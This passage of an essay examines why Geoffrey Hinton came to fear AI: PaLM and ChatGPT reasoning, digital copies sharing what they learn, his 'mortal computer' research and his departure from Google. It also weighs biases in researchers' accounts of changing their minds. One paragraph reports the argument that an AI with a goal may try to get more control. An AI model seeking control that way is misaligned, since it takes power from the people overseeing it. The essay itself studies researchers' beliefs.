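In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), Hinton said he was shocked when PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. Explaining a joke requires working out what the listener expects and how the punchline upsets it. According to Fortune (2024), which cites Wired, he had made up the joke himself, so the chatbot could not have found an explanation of it in its training text. He also tried jokes and brain teasers on ChatGPT, and said in Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* that it could do much more reasoning than people had thought possible a few years earlier.

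Hinton was also struck by how easily digital systems can share what they learn. A company can run thousands of identical copies of a neural network, each reading different text. Each copy works out how to adjust its connection strengths, and the copies then exchange these adjustments, so each benefits from what the others have read. People cannot do this because, as Hinton explained in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, every brain is wired differently, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's head. Someone who understands quantum mechanics has to teach it slowly, in words.

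Hinton had come to this comparison through his research on low-power computing. A digital chip uses a lot of energy to do exactly the same calculation every time. An analogue chip uses less energy by computing with physical quantities such as voltages, but no two chips behave in quite the same way. A network on such a chip has to learn to use that chip's quirks, so its connection strengths will not work on any other. Hinton called these machines "mortal computers" because what they have learned dies with the hardware.

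Geoffrey Hinton had assumed for decades that making machines more like brains would improve them. His attempts to build more brain-like AI saved power, but the AI worked less well and could pass on its knowledge only slowly, as a teacher does. He told Toronto Life that he had still believed the brain was superior "last year, and the year before that, and the 48 years before that".

The size of the networks supported Hinton's new conclusion that GPT-4's method of learning might be better than the brain's. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reports his estimate that the technology behind ChatGPT has between 500 billion and a trillion connections, while the brain has 100 trillion. Yet he thought GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person.

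Geoffrey Hinton told Time (2023) that he changed his mind over the course of February 2023, in what the magazine describes as a "slow eureka moment". He told Google in March that he would leave, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, and the news came out at the start of May. OpenAI announced GPT-4 in mid-March, so it may have strengthened his conclusion but cannot have caused it.

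Much of Hinton's reasoning was already in place in 2022. In GV's *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought* (2022), a podcast released eight days after Google announced PaLM, he contrasted mortal computers with "immortal" digital ones, whose knowledge can move to new hardware. But he described this as an advantage for tasks such as banking, where mistakes are costly. He was more excited about cheap mortal computers, and imagined a toaster that could discuss how its owner liked toast. He mentioned Google's large models and GPT-3, and said that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, had not hit any roadblocks. When his hosts asked about the future, he said nothing about danger.

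So by April 2022 Hinton knew that digital networks could be copied and believed that they would keep improving, but he still thought the brain worked better. Copying matters far more if the machines are intelligent, and PaLM and ChatGPT seem to have convinced him that they were. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* reports that he gave the same two reasons together in an October 2023 lecture, the rapid progress of language models and the ability of digital systems to copy themselves and share information.

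This changed his mind about the danger. He told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat", and he told The New Yorker's Joshua Rothman, in the WNYC interview, that he had come late to worrying about it. He then argued, as others had before him, that more control helps an AI reach almost any goal, so an AI with a goal may try to get more control. Like Bengio, he took an existing argument more seriously once he thought that the machines it described were close.

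Hinton's story supports the access view less than the part about jokes suggests. If the joke that shocked him was like those Google published in April 2022, he could have seen PaLM explain one ten months before he changed his mind. Lazarus does not record when Hinton first saw PaLM do this, and Hinton may have tried it late. But working at the company that built PaLM clearly did not change his mind when PaLM was new. Rothman suggests one reason, which he says many people in AI had mentioned to him, that people new to a modern chatbot notice its mistakes first and are impressed only after spending more time with it.

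The view that researchers responded to new evidence explains Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind better. PaLM and ChatGPT showed a kind of reasoning he had not expected, and his work on analogue computers gave him another reason to change his mind. That work was also new evidence, but it was only indirectly about chatbots, and few other researchers had it.

The salience view explains the timing of Hinton's warning better than the timing of his belief. He told Lazarus that working for an organisation leads to "inevitable self-censorship", even if nobody forbids anything. That could account for the two or three months between February and May, but it is unlikely to account for years of silence, because he had previously opposed autonomous weapons and left a job in the United States over the military's funding of AI research. He also gave other reasons for leaving Google, saying that at 75 he was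 finding technical work harder and that he could praise the company more credibly from outside. He probably did more to create public attention than to benefit from it. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist in British Columbia, told Toronto Life that Hinton's warning was a "thunderclap" and that people noticed because experts so rarely change sides.

### How far to trust these cases

All of these people described their earlier beliefs after changing them, and Hinton's interviews show the problem with this. DW reported that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or longer. Rothman understood that Hinton had once expected it to take perhaps 100 years to reach the AI of 2023. In the 2022 podcast, Hinton said he always believed true AI was about five years away, though he seems to have been joking. He may have had different milestones in mind each time, but it is still hard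 to tell how far his forecast moved. The podcast is more reliable about his earlier views because he recorded it before he had a change of mind to explain.

Journalists are also likely to collect the most dramatic stories. A researcher who tried GPT-3 in 2020, found it mildly interesting and went back to work is less likely to appear in Quanta Magazine. Matthew Barnett is one such researcher, since he got poor dialogue from GPT-3 and changed his mind only after ChatGPT.

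Another difficulty is that early users were often people who already expected a lot from language models. OpenAI's first users had to apply and give their reasons. Suppose that 30 of 100 researchers already believe in scaling, and that 60% of them apply for access, compared with 10% of the other 70. Then 18 of the 25 early users (72%) believe in scaling, but only 12 of the 75 who did not apply (16%) do. Early users would look much more convinced than everyone else even if using GPT-3 had not changed anyone's mind. The case of Potts, who expected GPT-3 to fail, is therefore stronger evidence than the cases of several enthusiasts.

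Using a chatbot can also strengthen whatever the user already thinks. Sejnowski compared Hofstadter's exchange with two interviews of LaMDA, an earlier Google model. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, found that LaMDA could follow social situations and reason about what other people think. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that it was sentient, and Google fired him after he said so to The Washington Post. But Lemoine had begun by telling LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient. Sejnowski proposed that a chatbot reflects its interviewer's intelligence and beliefs. He suggested testing this by having people rate the intelligence of both the interviewer and the model's replies to see whether the two scores rise together.

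The idea that a chatbot mirrors its user fits Lemoine and Hofstadter but not Potts or Bengio, who both started out looking for failures. It is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a conversation with a chatbot, whether the user comes away alarmed or reassured. Lemoine changed his mind early because he had early access, and most of his colleagues thought he was wrong.

Giving researchers access by lottery would be the cleanest way to separate the effect of using a model from the kind of people who sought to use it. Half of a group would get a model now and half in six months, and everyone would state their timelines and their estimates of the danger before and after. OpenAI's waiting list for GPT-3 came close to this by accident, because tens of thousands of people applied and the company let them in over many months, though not at random. A survey of applicants as they joined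 the list and again a year later could have compared people who were equally keen to use GPT-3 but had waited for different lengths of time.
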